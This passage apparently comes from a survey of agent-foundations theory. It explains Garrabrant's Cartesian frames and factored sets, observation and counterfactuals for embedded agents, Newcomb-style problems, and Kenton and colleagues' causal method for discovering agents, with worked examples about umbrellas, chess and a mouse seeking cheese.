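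In another test, two to five agents passed messages round a ring, as in the game of telephone. The factored representation needs 8 dimensions per agent, while the joint one needs 9ᴺ − 1 for *N* agents, or 59,048 for five. With three or more agents, the networks used within one dimension of the factored prediction for 95% of the variation. The joint representation would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for the same share with three, four and five agents.

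Hiding some of the outputs can undo the factoring. In another pair of agents, the ideal beliefs need 8 dimensions if the network is given both agents' outputs, and about 22 if it is given only one agent's. Over five versions of the process, networks given both agents' outputs used 16 dimensions on average, and those given only one agent's used 27. The networks with one agent's outputs used more dimensions in all ten comparisons, although those with both were also well above the ideal 8. So when a many-to-one map hides part of a system with simple independent parts, what remains can be harder to represent than the whole system.

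All of these networks were small, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had designed the hidden processes themselves. Nobody has yet shown the same in a large language model. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that *any* joint process of two sequences can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so finding such a description is significant only if its parts are small enough to save dimensions. A process may have several such descriptions, and Ehrlich and colleagues do not determine which one a transformer would learn.

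## Cartesian frames: agent and environment as two features

In a *Cartesian frame*, the agent and the environment each make one choice, and together these choices determine everything that happens. Ehrlich and colleagues instead describe a process as two agents that exchange outputs step by step. Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames in 2020, shortly before factored sets. A Cartesian frame already contains a product of two features and a map from that product to the worlds.

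Garrabrant was dissatisfied with the usual picture of an agent that sends actions to an environment and receives observations. In Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such an agent, a sharp boundary separates the agent from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds that the usual models divide the world into variables in one fixed way. He kept the boundary but allowed many ways to draw it through the same set of worlds. In a football match, for example, the agent can be a whole team, or a single player whose teammates are part of the environment.

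### Two choices, one world

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds *W* is a triple *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is a set of ways the agent can be, *E* is a set of ways the environment can be, and · is a function that gives one world, *a* · *e*, for each *a* in *A* and *e* in *E*. We can write a frame as a matrix, with a row for each element of *A* and a column for each element of *E*.

Suppose the weather is rain or sun, and the agent, who knows which, decides whether to take an umbrella:

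| Agent's plan | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Each row and column together determine a world, and every row can occur with every column. *A* and *E* are therefore the two factors of the product *A* × *E*, as long as each has at least two elements. But the map from pairs to worlds can be many-to-one. Here eight pairs give four worlds, two pairs to each, because each world fixes the weather but is compatible with two plans. For example, if the agent has an umbrella in the rain, it may have planned to take one whatever the weather or only if it rained.

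The drug example had the same structure, with treatment in place of weather and the patient's type in place of the plan. Like a patient's type, a plan consists of two answers, what to do in rain and what to do in sun. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) builds the matrix from these answers, starting with one frame for rain and another for sun, each with the rows "take" and "leave". In their *product*, the agent chooses a row from each frame and the environment chooses which frame applies.

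Garrabrant does not favour either of two ways to describe the agent's options. The first, which may seem more natural, treats "take it" and "leave it" as basic and the other two rows as more complicated policies. In the second, the agent decides whether its umbrella should match the weather, which makes "take it" a more complicated policy.

### Control and observation

An *event* is a set of worlds, such as the two worlds with rain. Garrabrant defines what an agent can do about an event *S* as follows:

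- The agent can *ensure* *S* if some row lies entirely inside *S*.
- It can *prevent* *S* if some row lies entirely outside *S*.
- It can *control* *S* if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can *observe* *S* if, for any two rows *a*₀ and *a*₁, there is a row *a* that follows the policy "if *S*, do *a*₀; otherwise, do *a*₁".

The last condition means that, for every column *e*, *a* · *e* equals *a*₀ · *e* if *a* · *e* is in *S* and *a*₁ · *e* if it is not.

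| Event | Ensure | Prevent | Control | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | yes, by taking it | yes, by leaving it | yes | no |
| Rain | no | no | no | yes |
| Umbrella if and only if rain | yes, by the third plan | yes, by the fourth plan | yes | no |
| Umbrella and rain | no | yes, by leaving it | no | no |

The agent can't ensure or prevent rain, because every row contains a world with rain and a world with sun. But it can observe rain, because the matrix includes all four ways of combining an action for rain with an action for sun. It can't observe "umbrella", because no row represents the policy "if I have an umbrella, leave it; otherwise, take it".

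If the agent doesn't know the weather, only the first two rows remain. It can still control whether it has an umbrella, but it can no longer observe rain or control whether the umbrella matches the weather.

This definition of observation is strict. If we delete only the fourth row, the agent can still look outside and take an umbrella when it rains. But by this definition it no longer observes rain, because it can't choose to take an umbrella only when it's sunny. Garrabrant suggests that a later version could require only a restricted class of policies, such as continuous ones.

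In Garrabrant's definition, an agent observes an event if it can make its choice depend on that event, which has little to do with perception. A bystander with one row and a column for each of the four worlds observes every event, because it never has anything to choose between. An agent with a row for each of the four worlds and only one column controls every event except the impossible one and the certain one, and it observes only those two, because its choice alone decides which world is actual.

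### Why no event is both

If *E* has at least one element, no event is both controllable and observable. The proof has two steps.

1. If *S* is observable, each column lies entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it. Suppose instead that in some column *e*, *a*₀ · *e* is outside *S* and *a*₁ · *e* is inside. Let *a* be a row that follows "if *S*, do *a*₀; otherwise, do *a*₁". If *a* · *e* is in *S*, it equals *a*₀ · *e*, which is outside *S*. If *a* · *e* is outside *S*, it equals *a*₁ · *e*, which is inside. Both cases are contradictions.
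2. If *S* is controllable, one row lies entirely inside *S* and another entirely outside, so every column has a world inside *S* and a world outside it. Since there is at least one column, *S* is not observable.

The condition on *E* is necessary because, in a matrix with rows but no columns, every event trivially satisfies both definitions.

The first step also shows that if an agent can both ensure and observe an event, the event is inevitable. If the agent can ensure the event, every column contains at least one world in the event. If the agent can also observe it, every column must then lie entirely inside the event. The converse of the first step is false. When the agent doesn't know the weather, the rain column still contains only worlds with rain, but the agent has no row for responding to the weather.

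Garrabrant sees a possible connection between this result and time, because what an agent can base its choice on seems to come before what the choice controls.

### Morphisms and Chu spaces

To compare agents, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper with the same title as the slides, use morphisms between frames over the same worlds. A morphism from (*A*, *E*, ·) to (*B*, *F*, ⋆) consists of a function *g* from *A* to *B* and a function *h* from *F* to *E* such that

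*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* for all *a* in *A* and *f* in *F*.

We can think of a morphism as an interface that lets the first agent act in the second agent's environment. The function *g* translates the first agent's choices into choices of the second agent. The first agent's choices only have results in its own environment, so *h* has to run in the opposite direction and translate each state of the second agent's environment into a state of the first agent's environment. The equation requires the first agent's choice and the translated state to give the same world as the translated choice and the original state.

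In the paper's example, a driver chooses a road, and the "worlds" are numbers for how much she likes the result:

| Road | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose she knows only the first two roads and then discovers the third, the country road. Matching each old road and each kind of weather with itself gives a morphism from the smaller frame to the larger one. No morphism goes the other way, because the country road always gives 6 and the smaller frame contains no 6. A morphism from one frame to another means that the second agent is at least as strong as the first.

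Mathematicians already knew these objects as *Chu spaces*. A Chu space over a set *K* has a set of points, a set of attributes and a function that gives an element of *K* for each point and attribute. Morphisms between Chu spaces are the same as those between frames. In *Big Toy Models*, Abramsky (2009) traces the idea to Po-Hsiang Chu's appendix to a 1979 monograph by Michael Barr, and notes that Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher later introduced this version independently under the name "games".

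Abramsky uses Chu spaces to represent physical systems. The points are the states of a system, the attributes are yes/no questions about it, and each entry is the probability that the answer is yes. For quantum systems, he obtains a representation in which the morphisms correspond exactly to the physical symmetries. This application doesn't involve choice. Garrabrant introduces choice by interpreting the rows as options and defining control and observation.

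Both applications treat identical rows as one. In Abramsky's application, two vectors that give the same probability for every question represent the same physical state. In Garrabrant's, two plans that lead to the same world in every column are the same choice. Identical columns also count as one. Two frames are equivalent if they match after all duplicates are merged. Swapping the rows and columns of a frame gives another frame, in which the old environment is the agent.

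In a comment headed *Category-theory-first approaches*, Garrabrant says that he is not especially proficient in category theory and that someone who is could rebuild the whole framework and make it much better.

### Coarser and finer worlds

If *V* describes the worlds in less detail than *W*, a function *p* sends each world in *W* to its description in *V*. Applying *p* to every entry in the matrix of a frame over *W* gives a frame over *V*. The agent and environment keep the same choices, although some of them may become duplicates.

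An agent may observe an event at one level of detail but not at another. Suppose the agent has to look outside to learn the weather, and the worlds record whether it looked:

| Agent's plan | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it without looking | umbrella | umbrella |
| Leave it without looking | no umbrella | no umbrella |
| Look, take it only if it rains | umbrella, looked | no umbrella, looked |
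| Look, take it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, looked | umbrella, looked |

The agent can't observe rain here. It would need an option that matches the first row in rain and the second in sun, which would mean responding to the weather without looking. If we leave out whether the agent looked, we get the original matrix back, and the agent can observe rain. In Garrabrant's prime detector example, the agent can observe whether a number is prime only when the worlds leave out the temperature.

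Garrabrant and colleagues hope that this will help with a problem the statistician Leonard Savage raised. People make decisions using a simplified set of possibilities, and Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in the simplified problem would also be best in a more detailed one. With frames, we can write down both problems and the map between them, but the map alone doesn't provide that guarantee.

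### Parts of an agent

An *additive subagent* has the same columns as the original agent but only some of its rows. For example, the driver becomes an additive subagent of her earlier self if she commits to avoiding the country road. An agent that ignores the weather is an additive subagent of one that can respond to it.

A *multiplicative subagent* is like a member of a team. Suppose *x* is the member's choice, *y* is the choice of the rest of the team, and *z* is the state of the team's environment. Together they determine the world *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*). The team's frame has a row for each pair (*x*, *y*) and a column for each *z*. The member's frame has a row for each *x* and a column for each pair (*y*, *z*), so the teammates are part of the member's environment.

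Rohin Shah uses the example of two people who can each press a button. The worlds record only whether anyone pressed it, so Alice's frame is:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice doesn't press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that someone presses the button but can't prevent it, and the same is true of Bob. Together, they can control whether anyone presses it. However, we can't deduce this from their separate frames, which would look the same if Charlie could also press the button. If the worlds recorded who had pressed it, the frames would rule Charlie out.

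We can divide a single agent in the same way. In the umbrella example, one part can decide what to do in rain and another what to do in sun. The part responsible for rain controls nothing, because its choice makes no difference when the sun shines.

In general, *C* is a subagent of *D* if we can describe *C*'s agent as playing a game whose outcomes are *D*'s choices. This game is a frame, *Z*, whose worlds are *D*'s rows. *C* is then equivalent to the frame that has *Z*'s rows and a column for each way of pairing a column of *Z* with one of *D*. The subagent is additive if *Z* has only one column, and multiplicative if every row of *D* appears as an entry in *Z*.

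Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent combines the additive and multiplicative kinds. If *D* commits to the rows that occur in *Z*, the result is an additive subagent of *D*. Every remaining row occurs in *Z*, so *C* is a multiplicative subagent of this additive subagent.

### Putting choices in order

A frame can describe a long process if its rows are complete policies and its worlds are complete histories. *Time in Cartesian Frames* gives an example in which Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third.

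Yosef has eight policies. He can start with 0 or 1 and then write 0, write 1, copy Zoe's digit or write its opposite. Zoe has four policies for responding to his first digit. Together they have 32 pairs of policies, and four pairs lead to each of the eight numbers.

Zoe's digit is not observable in this frame. If her policy is to copy Yosef's first digit, her column contains both numbers with second digit 0 and numbers with second digit 1. By the first step of the proof, this can't happen for an observable event. Yosef sees her digit before he writes his last digit, but by then he has already chosen his first.

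Garrabrant represents this later point of view by *externalising* the first digit, which moves that choice into the environment. After merging duplicates, the new frame has four columns, one for each possible pair of values for the first two digits. It has 16 rows, one for each way to choose the third digit based on the first two. The agent has more rows despite having less control, because each policy in the old frame fixed the first digit and so didn't need to specify which third digit Yosef would write if the first had been different.

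| Question | Before the first digit | After the first digit | After the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first digit 1? | controllable | observable | observable |
| Is the second digit 1? | neither | observable | observable |
| Is the third digit 1? | controllable | controllable | observable |

The middle column describes all of Yosef's decisions from that point on, including how he will respond to Zoe, so her digit is observable even before she writes it.

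More generally, for each moment we can partition the complete histories by grouping together those that agree up to that moment. Later moments give finer partitions. If we externalise each partition in turn, we get a sequence of agents, each a multiplicative subagent of the ones before. Garrabrant proves that along this sequence the agent never gains control of an event or loses the ability to observe one.

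But the modeller has to supply the partitions and say that they represent moments. Garrabrant wanted to derive time from more basic structure, and he acknowledged he had "only really touched the surface" of the subject.

### Armstrong's translation

Armstrong translated Cartesian frames into his generalised models. The features of the translated model are the agent's choice, the environment's choice and the world. The model allows every combination of their values, and its distribution *Q* gives a combination positive probability exactly when its two choices lead to its world. The umbrella frame has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations, of which eight have positive probability. We could give each of these eight a probability of 1/8, but many other distributions would also meet this condition. Any of them would include probabilities for the agent's choices, which Garrabrant does not specify.

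In Armstrong's example, an agent decides whether to go for a walk and whether to think about red or green, and the environment either contains bears or is safe. The agent's four options and the environment's two states give eight worlds, or four if the worlds leave out the colour. Morphisms between frames require the same set of worlds, so none connects the eight-world version to the four-world one. In Armstrong's system, dropping the colour is an ordinary morphism. He can also split the agent's choice into two features, the colour and the walk, and still have the worlds record only one of them.

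His further claim that every morphism between frames comes from a morphism between generalised models fails under his own conditions, at least when all the probabilities are defined. Suppose we go from the agent that ignores the weather to the one that can respond to it. The plan "take it only if it rains" must have positive probability in the new model. But nothing in the old model corresponds to that plan, so the backward inequality for generalised models requires its probability to be zero.

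A similar problem arises if the old frame has a column with no match in the new one. The translation therefore works only for morphisms that match every row and every column, and two frames connected by such a morphism differ only in duplicate rows and columns. We could give unmatched choices probability zero, but then *Q* would no longer determine which worlds those choices lead to.

### Objections

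A frame can describe almost anything as an agent. To show this, Shah treats the atmosphere as an agent that either traps sunlight or doesn't, and the ice sheets as an environment that either melts or doesn't. The world is hot if both happen, cool if neither does and neutral otherwise. This atmosphere can prevent a hot world by not trapping sunlight. The definition of a frame allows this, so we couldn't use that definition to find the agents inside a neural network, for example.

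Garrabrant replies that a frame is a perspective we adopt, and that the theory studies what an agent could do from that perspective and how different perspectives are related. This is a fair defence of a theory of options, but it means that the modeller must already know where to draw the boundary or have some other reason for preferring one boundary to another.

The lack of probability is a more practical problem. If we add a third column to the umbrella matrix for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls anything, because it can't prevent the meteor. This is true even if the chance of a meteor is one in a billion. Garrabrant defines an operation that deletes the column, which amounts to assuming there will be no meteor, but nothing in the frame lets us judge when that assumption is reasonable.

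Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities for the environment's states as future work, because without them we can't say that an agent maximises expected utility. But Garrabrant told the AXRP podcast that he didn't plan to use probability much, and that factored sets let him keep the part of independence that doesn't require probability.

Loops between prediction and action are harder to represent in a Cartesian frame. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box if and only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The usual matrix has a row for each choice and two columns, one for the closed box being full and one for it being empty. If the predictor is never wrong, two of the four entries are impossible, but a frame must have a possible world for every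 combination of row and column.

We can fix this by using a single column and letting the agent's choice determine both the prediction and the contents of the box. The agent then controls whether the box is full. But this doesn't work if the agent sees the prediction before it chooses, because it could then plan to do the opposite of the prediction, and no world contains both that plan and a correct prediction.

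Garrabrant answers that an agent can only examine predictions of itself that leave out some detail, because a complete simulation of the agent wouldn't fit inside its own reasoning. He wants to treat such a prediction as a coarser version of the decision and place it earlier in time. A frame has only two basic features, which combine freely, but a decision and its coarser version constrain each other. He also called it "a major open problem" to extend frames to agents that are uncertain about logic and mathematics, since frames take a set of possible worlds for granted.

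### Why Garrabrant moved on

Garrabrant told AXRP that after finishing Cartesian frames he was dissatisfied with the function from *A* × *E* to *W*. He had wanted to derive notions such as time from something simpler, but he thought this function should itself be derived. A function is a relation that gives exactly one result for each input, so he preferred to start with relations and treat that requirement as an extra condition.

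He had the same objection to the product *A* × *E*. Writing it as a product assumes that we can change the agent's choice while holding the environment fixed, and change the environment while holding the choice fixed. He wanted to know what this assumption means, which led him to orthogonality. In a factored set, the agent's choice and the environment's state can be any two orthogonal variables, and the world can be any variable that they determine together. Neither the choice nor the state has to be a factor, so the same factored set can contain many divisions into agent and environment.

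He also found a version of the subagent relation for factored sets. Let *C* be the subagent's choice, *D* the larger agent's choice and *W* the part of the world we care about. *C* is a subagent of *D* if *C* and *W* are orthogonal given *D*. For example, suppose a team affects the outside world only through its official decisions. Once we know those decisions, a member's contribution to the internal discussion gives no further information about the outside world.

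Unlike the original relation, this one is symmetric in *C* and *W*, so the outside world also counts as a subagent of the team. Garrabrant said the translation may have lost something here. He was content to let the definition cover variables that nobody would call agents, but he admitted he was more confused than before about how to define an agent in factored sets.

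## Agents, observation and counterfactuals in factored sets

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, whereas most theories of rational choice place the agent outside it. Such an agent can't model the world in every detail, because the model has to fit inside the world, and it has to reason about itself as one more physical object. It may also choose by predicting an outcome that depends on its choice, as a chess player does when she guesses her opponent's reply.

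In AXRP's interview with Garrabrant, Daniel Filan uses a game of Go to describe such a loop. If a player's forecast is a simplified version of what happens, it is a function of what happens, so an arrow runs from the outcome to the forecast. A second arrow runs from the forecast to the move, and a third from the move to the outcome. Causal graphs don't allow this cycle.

### A forecast before a choice

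Garrabrant's essay *Saving Time* (MIRI, 2021) proposes that the loop comes from confusing an outcome with a coarse description of it. The coarse description can come before the choice, and the detailed outcome after it. Causal graphs have trouble expressing this because the natural arrow runs from the detailed variable to the coarse one, which is the wrong direction here. If we reverse the arrow, we can still add a second copy of the coarse variable after the detailed one, and the graph doesn't distinguish the two copies.

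A small factored set can express the order. Suppose a chess player can castle or advance a pawn, and her opponent then attacks or defends, with either a knight or a bishop. There are three yes/no factors:

- **His mood.** He attacks if he is in an attacking mood and defends otherwise. She can read his mood perfectly.
- **Her habit.** She normally castles if she expects an attack and advances a pawn if she doesn't, but she may do the opposite.
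- **His habit.** He normally uses a knight if she has castled and a bishop if she hasn't, but he may do the opposite.

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Her forecast: will he attack? | his mood |
| Her move | his mood, her habit |
| His full reply | his mood, her habit, his habit |

Her forecast is strictly before her move, and her move is strictly before his full reply. The forecast is also a coarse version of the reply, because anyone who sees the reply knows whether he attacked. There is no cycle, because the forecast and the reply are different variables at different places in the order.

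However, the forecast in this example is about something her move can't change. This is partly true of any forecast that is strictly before a choice, because the choice's history must contain a factor that the forecast's history lacks. Changing that factor can change the choice but never the forecast.

A chess player usually wants to know how her opponent's reply depends on her move. We can replace the opponent's mood with a factor for his policy: always attack, never attack, attack only if she castles, or attack only if she advances the pawn. If she knows his policy and usually chooses her move accordingly, the policy is strictly before her move. But the policy is not a coarse version of the finished game, because the game shows only his reply to the move she made. Her forecast therefore doesn't describe the outcome, so this case has no loop to remove.

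Forecasts can also be wrong. If we add a factor for misreading the opponent's mood, her forecast is no longer a function of his reply, but it is still strictly before her move, and her move is still strictly before his full reply. When Filan raised this point, Garrabrant agreed that a model isn't really a function of reality, but said that simplified descriptions often treat it as one, much as we assume that two calculators will give the same answer even though either could break.

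The proposal matters more in Newcomb's problem, where the forecast is about the agent's own choice. Suppose one factor is whether she takes one box or both, and another is which hand she uses. The prediction's history contains only the first factor, while the history of her full action contains both, so the prediction is strictly before the full action. The choice between one box and two, taken alone, has the same history as the prediction. Garrabrant told AXRP that if she can't see the prediction, this order conflicts with physical time but creates no loop. A loop appears when she can partly simulate the predictor and respond to its prediction.

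MIRI also describes two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Each one's cooperation then seems to cause the other's. The essay suggests that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program's actual computation, but it gives no factored set for this case.

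### When an agent can assume that something is true

The last part of Garrabrant's 2021 paper applies factored sets to embedded agents. He warns that it is much more speculative than the rest. It defines observation, counterfactuals and conditional time, but contains no theorems about them. The definitions of observation and counterfactuals are built from orthogonality, so we can still use the fundamental theorem to work out what they require of probabilities. It is an open question whether these definitions capture what people mean by the words.

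Let *A* be the agent's options, *E* an event and *W* everything the agent cares about. *A* *observes* *E* with respect to *W* if:

- *A* is orthogonal to whether *E* happens, and
- *A* is orthogonal to *W*, given that *E* doesn't happen.

Under these conditions, the agent can safely choose as if *E* were true, even when it is false. Its choice can't affect whether *E* is true, and if *E* is false, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about.

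Garrabrant mentions two thought experiments in which this fails. In *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov proposed, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you a much larger sum, but only if you would have paid on tails. In Gary Drescher's *transparent Newcomb* problem, you can see inside both boxes. We can assume that the predictor fills the large box only if it expects you to leave the other box behind when you see the large one full.

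| What the agent decides | Event | Choice orthogonal to the event? | Choice irrelevant if the event doesn't happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to take an umbrella in rain | rain | yes | yes |
| Whether to pay on tails | tails | yes | no |
| Whether to take only the large box if it is full | large box is full | no | yes |

The agent observes only the rain. In counterfactual mugging, someone who assumes the coin landed tails will see no reason to pay, but a policy of not paying means she gets no prize on heads. In transparent Newcomb, her policy decides whether the box is full, so she can't treat its contents as settled. In both cases she receives the information in the ordinary sense, but under the definition she should not reason as if the other possibility had disappeared.

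An agent can observe a whole variable, such as the weather, only if it can be divided into parts that each observe one of the variable's values. Suppose the factors are the weather and the two parts of the umbrella plan, one for rain and one for sun. Each part observes the weather it is for, so the agent observes the weather as a whole. An agent with a single factor that sets its action regardless of the weather can't be divided this way. Both results agree with the umbrella matrix.

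Garrabrant also suggests treating orthogonality as an assumption an agent makes to simplify its decision. An agent that sees heads might assume that its choice has no effect in the worlds where the coin landed tails. The assumption may be only approximately true, but his definition has no measure of how close an agent comes to observing something.

### Agency and the direction of time

MIRI describes agency as "time travel" because an agent models the future and acts on the model, so consequences appear to cause the actions that produce them. Factored sets make this description harder to use as a definition, because nothing has travelled back in time if the model comes before the action.

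Garrabrant's suggested way out is *conditional time*. *X* is before *Y* given *E* if the history of *X* given *E* is contained in the history of *Y* given *E*. For example, suppose a coin decides whether Alice or Bob moves first, and whoever moves second either copies the first move or does the opposite. One factor is the coin, and each player has a yes/no factor of their own:

| What we know | History of Alice's move | History of Bob's move |
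|---|---|---|
| nothing | coin, Alice's factor, Bob's factor | coin, Alice's factor, Bob's factor |
| Alice moves first | Alice's factor | Alice's factor, Bob's factor |
| Bob moves first | Alice's factor, Bob's factor | Bob's factor |

Alice's move is strictly before Bob's in the second row and strictly after it in the third. When we know nothing, they tie.

Garrabrant told AXRP that an agent might be something whose internal time disagrees with physical time. In a person's planning, the meal she will eat comes before the drive to the shop, because it is her reason for driving. Conditional time might describe this precisely, but he called that "a vague hope". Disagreement between two orders can't be enough for agency, because two simple machines that print bits could replace Alice and Bob without changing the table.

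### When a counterfactual is well posed

The chimera function gives a simple way to ask "what if?" about factors. But many questions, like what would happen if the mean of two bits were ½, are about variables that several factors determine together.

Garrabrant calls a variable *counterfactable* if its value determines every factor in its history. A new value for the variable then determines which factors to change and how. In the chess example with the three yes/no factors, her forecast is counterfactable because its history contains only his mood, which the forecast determines. Her move isn't counterfactable, because castling could mean that she expected an attack and followed her habit, or that she expected a defence and broke her habit.

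Suppose he was in a defending mood, both players followed their habits, and she advanced a pawn. He therefore defended with a bishop. What if she had castled?

| Change that makes her castle | His reply |
|---|---|
| She breaks her habit | he defends with a knight |
| He is in an attacking mood | he attacks with a knight |

He uses a knight either way, so "Which piece would he have used?" has a definite answer. "Would he have attacked?" doesn't.

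Under Garrabrant's weaker definition, *X* is counterfactable *relative to* *W* if the factors in the history of *X*, taken together, are orthogonal to *W* given *X*. In other words, once we know *X*, how it came about makes no difference to *W*. Once we know her move, the piece he uses depends only on his habit, which is not in the history of her move. But whether he attacks still depends on his mood, which is part of that history. So her move is counterfactable relative to the piece he uses but not relative to his full reply.

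We can make the second question well posed by adding the missing detail and asking, "What if she had castled although she expected a defence?" This question has a definite answer because we can infer his mood and her habit from the forecast and the move together.

One later proposal treats the two standard decision theories as rules for adding such detail. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would bring about, and *evidential decision theory* evaluates it by what to expect upon learning that the agent took it. Suppose he is in an attacking mood with probability 0.4 and she breaks her habit with probability 0.1. The causal rule leaves his mood alone, so if she castles, the chance of an attack is 40%. The evidential rule weighs the ways she could come to castle by their probabilities:

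*P*(attack | castle) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

The two rules agree if every option is counterfactable relative to what the agent cares about, because then it doesn't matter how an option comes about. The proposal rejects both as general rules. In a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike, some of the reasoning behind a choice is common to both players and some is private. Only changing the common part would also change the other player's choice. The right detail depends on how the agent reaches its decision, which the definition of counterfactability doesn't specify.

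Perhaps no real event is counterfactable. The full history of a snowstorm might include most of the Earth's past, and we couldn't infer all of that from any description of the storm. We can take earlier facts as given, which often shortens the history, or ask only about a coarse *W*. Counterfactability might also be a matter of degree, but the definitions don't provide a scale.

*Screening off* also gives a test for summaries. Garrabrant suggests that *Y* is a good abstraction of a complicated structure *X* if, given *Y*, *X* is orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. We could apply this test to an AI system's report to its overseers. If the report leaves out something they care about in the computation behind it, they can't reliably judge the computation's consequences. Recording the whole computation would meet the condition, but the overseers would still have to find the relevant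 part.

Two more recent approaches use probabilities to answer counterfactual questions. One of them, *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), forms the product of a set of factual outcomes and a set of counterfactual ones, and puts a probability distribution on the pairs. For a fair coin tossed once in each world, the distribution could make the results independent or make them always equal. In a factored set, by contrast, the factors describe a single world, and whatever we don't change stays exactly the same. A distribution on pairs can also express partial similarity between the two worlds, but somebody has to choose the distribution.

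*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers agents whose policies may be functionally related, so an agent can't assume that the others' policies would stay the same if it acted differently. A probability distribution over the allowed universes determines how the others would respond. In an *embedded equilibrium*, every agent's policy is a best response when deviations are evaluated this way. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. This approach gives an answer about how the others would respond where a factored set might only show that the question lacks detail, but the answer depends on the distribution the agents have agreed on.

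### Agents as systems that adapt

Garrabrant's definitions don't identify which variables belong to an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses causal graphs to do this. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

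Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right but slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If we move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, these chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It also goes left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes it slip with probability 0.75.

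To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a second node, its mechanism, which records how the variable depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule is the mechanism of its decision. The rule responds to changes in the mechanisms for the mouse's position and for getting the cheese, so arrows run from both of them to the rule.

Further experiments show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The mouse responds to the cheese's location even when getting the cheese has no further effects, as long as its decision can still affect where it goes. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm therefore labels getting the cheese as the utility and the choice of direction as the decision.

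The procedure provably recovers the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions: (1) agents choose optimally after every change; (2) they break ties in a fixed way; (3) experimenters can replace any mechanism with any deterministic function; (4) only decisions respond to changes in the way just described; and (5) each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents. When a human and a robot share the same utility, the fifth assumption fails and the procedure classifies them as one agent.

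Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of its origin we include. A thermostat doesn't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. So the thermostat counts as an agent only if we include its design process. Similarly, the training process of a reinforcement learning system usually counts as an agent, but the fixed policy it produces usually doesn't.

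Kenton and colleagues' test can detect influence that an ordinary graph does not show. An earlier proposal would reward a recommender system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the system has no reason to change the user's opinions. But if the model is built from data on past users, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks and hence the system's policy. By this test, the system may then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

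Kenton and colleagues say their definition closely matches Garrabrant's idea of agency as time travel. The mouse's decision affects its position, while the mechanism for its position affects its decision rule. The apparent backward influence comes from how outcomes depend on actions, as with the chess player who knew her opponent's policy, and doesn't require a coarse description of the actual outcome. If two players' policies respond to each other, the graph can have a cycle among the mechanisms, which Kenton and colleagues allow. Such a cycle may have no solution, one or several, just as a game may have several equilibria. A factored set would need some way to choose among the solutions before the policies could be functions of its state.

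We can describe the mouse with a factored set whose factors include the slipperiness of the ice and the probable location of the cheese. The mouse's decision is then strictly before whether it gets the cheese. But a device that reads both settings and always gives the same answer as the mouse would have the same place in the order. Kenton and colleagues can distinguish the two by making the outcome independent of the mouse's position, because the mouse then stops responding to the ice and the device doesn't. A modeller could add a factor for that change, but the theory of factored sets doesn't identify the resulting pattern as agency.

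Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables so that no value of one excludes a value of another. This rules out a graph that contains both a decision and a coarse version of it, though factored sets can easily represent both. Their method also leaves open whether an agent in counterfactual mugging may reason as if the coin had landed tails. It identifies agents and their goals through experiments, whereas Garrabrant's definitions describe what a given agent can take for granted.

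### Finding the agent first

It may be possible to find a factorisation without knowing where the agent is, but the factors won't identify the agent. The chess example has eight possible games, which differ in whether he attacks, which move she makes and which piece he uses. These three features also form a factorisation, in which the attack and her move are orthogonal and neither is before the other. With the probabilities given above, her move and his attack are correlated, so the data would count against this factorisation. Whether he attacks is also independent of whether she follows her habit, so by the earlier argument about two bits, his choice to attack or defend comes strictly before her move.

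We still couldn't conclude from the data that she had forecast anything, because both players might be responding to an open file on the board. The factored set would be the same, with the open file in place of his mood. Garrabrant points out that a model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame without a label for which factor is the agent. The modeller has to add that label, and then decide what the agent cares about, before the definition of observation can apply.

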